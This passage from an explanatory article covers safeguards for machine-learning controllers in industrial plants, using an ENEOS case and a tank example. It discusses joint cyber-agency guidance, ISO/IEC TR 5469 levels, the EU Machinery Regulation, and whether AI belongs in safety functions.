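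*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the two building trials as field experiments rather than a lasting rollout, and does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues, however, say their core algorithm is similar to the one in the data centres. Whether the system counts as reinforcement learning makes little difference to the safeguards, because either way a network trained on sensor data predicts the results of each action, and a false reading can corrupt those predictions.

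### Advice from the cyber agencies

In December 2025, nine agencies from the United States and six allied countries published joint advice on using AI in industrial control. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which lists the American cybersecurity agency CISA first, covers uses ranging from maintenance forecasts to direct control of equipment.

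The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors, such as those for vibration, temperature or voltage, or against their own senses. They also tell operators to set thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional control. Where AI changes the control logic itself, a person should step in at points set by safety thresholds or readings from other sensors.

In the tank example from the earlier sections, the plant could switch from AI control to a conventional controller whenever the pressure gauge and the float differ by more than 0.2 m. With the light liquid, the gauge shows 70% of the true level, so the switch would happen at a true level of about 0.67 m, long before the tank overflows. This prevents an overflow only if the conventional controller uses the float, because with the pressure gauge it would overfill the tank too.

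A human reviewer has the same problem. An ENEOS operator who compared each recommendation with the panel could catch a strange command, but not one that looked sensible because the level reading was false. NHTSA raised a similar concern about Tesla drivers, because the warnings meant for them depended on the cameras that had failed.

The agencies advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. After its six-month review, ENEOS gave its AI more autonomy than this advice favours. That choice is defensible, because people who must approve a recommendation every 15 minutes may soon stop checking if it is nearly always correct. The agencies also warn that relying on AI can erode the skills operators need when it fails. Independent limits that work without constant attention seem a better main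 defence than routine human approval, with people still free to intervene.

The agencies are blunter about large language models, which can make up plausible but false information. They conclude that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. This warning does not directly apply to ENEOS's controller, which sets two valves and produces no text, but the agencies also caution more generally that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently.

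### What is law and what is advice?

The agencies' guidance is voluntary and creates no legal duties. Technical standards are usually voluntary too, unless a law, regulator or contract requires them.

The most relevant international document so far is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024). It is a technical report, so it gives engineers information but sets no requirements for certifying a product. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to the text, mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

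TR 5469 sorts uses of AI into levels by how directly they affect a safety function, such as the tank's high-level trip. The table adds an example for each level.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system and can make its decisions | A network decides when to close the inlet in an emergency |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but can't make its decisions | A network warns that the float may be stuck |
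| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | A program helps to write or test the trip's software |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller fills the tank, and an ordinary trip guards it |
| D | Is separated well enough to have no effect on it | A program forecasts next month's deliveries |

The ENEOS controller probably belongs at level C. Such a controller is outside the safety function, but it can change how often a plant needs that function. If a trip fails in one emergency out of 100 and the old controller caused an emergency every ten years, the tank would overflow about once in 1,000 years. With the same trip, a learned controller that caused an emergency every year would make the tank overflow about once in 100 years.

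The document also sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can check it. The first can meet existing safety standards as it is, the second needs additional methods, such as extra testing, to fill the gaps, and the third has no known set of methods that reduces the risk enough. At levels A to C, the AI must finish learning before operation, which ENEOS's simulator-trained model seems to have done. The cooling controller retrained itself every day, so in a safety-related plant it would fit only at level D.

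TR 5469 recommends surrounding a learned controller with much the same backup controllers and supervisors as the previous section described. It warns that crude limits can constrain the learned controller so tightly that it merely imitates the limiter, which defeats its purpose. It also recommends diversity among redundant parts, including sensors.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will go further by setting requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for Part 1, says engineers should use that part alongside existing functional-safety standards. It covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard AI. Part 3 will give worked examples, and the comment period on its draft closed in April 2026, according to IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. Even when finished, TS 22440 will be a technical specification, not a law.

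The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is binding and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. If a safety component has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, an outside body must assess whether it complies. This category covers AI that performs a safety function, so a learned controller would not fall into it merely because it works beside a conventional interlock.

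In 2024, nuclear regulators in Canada, Britain and the United States published joint principles on AI, which are also advisory. Existing nuclear law still applies whatever kind of controller a plant uses. For example, the American rule on checking valve position lights against other instruments would matter just as much if a learned controller read the lights.

### Should AI perform safety functions?

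ENEOS takes the cautious side of this argument, on its manager's principle that the AI model "was never the only safety barrier". Conventional trips are easier to analyse. A float switch, for example, has few parts, and engineers know most of the ways it fails. A network's behaviour depends on its training data, which may leave out the rare conditions a safety function is meant to handle.

Testing can't easily make up for this. To show with 95% confidence that a device fails in no more than one emergency out of 100, engineers would need about 300 successful tests in a row, and for one in 1,000 they would need about 3,000. The tests would also have to resemble the emergencies the device will face, because a single unfamiliar sensor fault could make them all irrelevant. TR 5469 acknowledges that statistical evidence depends on this resemblance.

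The argument for allowing AI in safety functions is that some hazards have no simple sensor. A float can detect a high liquid level, but no equally simple switch can recognise a person walking towards a machine in a cluttered yard. A camera with a trained network might, so banning it could leave that person less protected. TR 5469's reason for considering AI in safety functions is that it offers new ways to reduce risk. The EU's regulation similarly requires outside assessment of AI instead of banning it.

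Each side is right about some hazards. A network in the safety function adds uncertainty for little gain when a simple, independent device can detect the danger, as on the tank and probably on the ENEOS tower. But a ban is much harder to defend when no such device exists, because ruling out an imperfect detector would leave none at all.

Engineers can also let a network trigger a shutdown without letting it prevent one. If the network on the tank detected a mismatch between the gauge and the inflow, it could close the inlet early, while the float would still close it at 3.6 m regardless of the network's output. If the network missed a fault, the tank would be no less protected than before. False alarms would still interrupt production, and the benefit would disappear if managers tested the float less often because the network was there.
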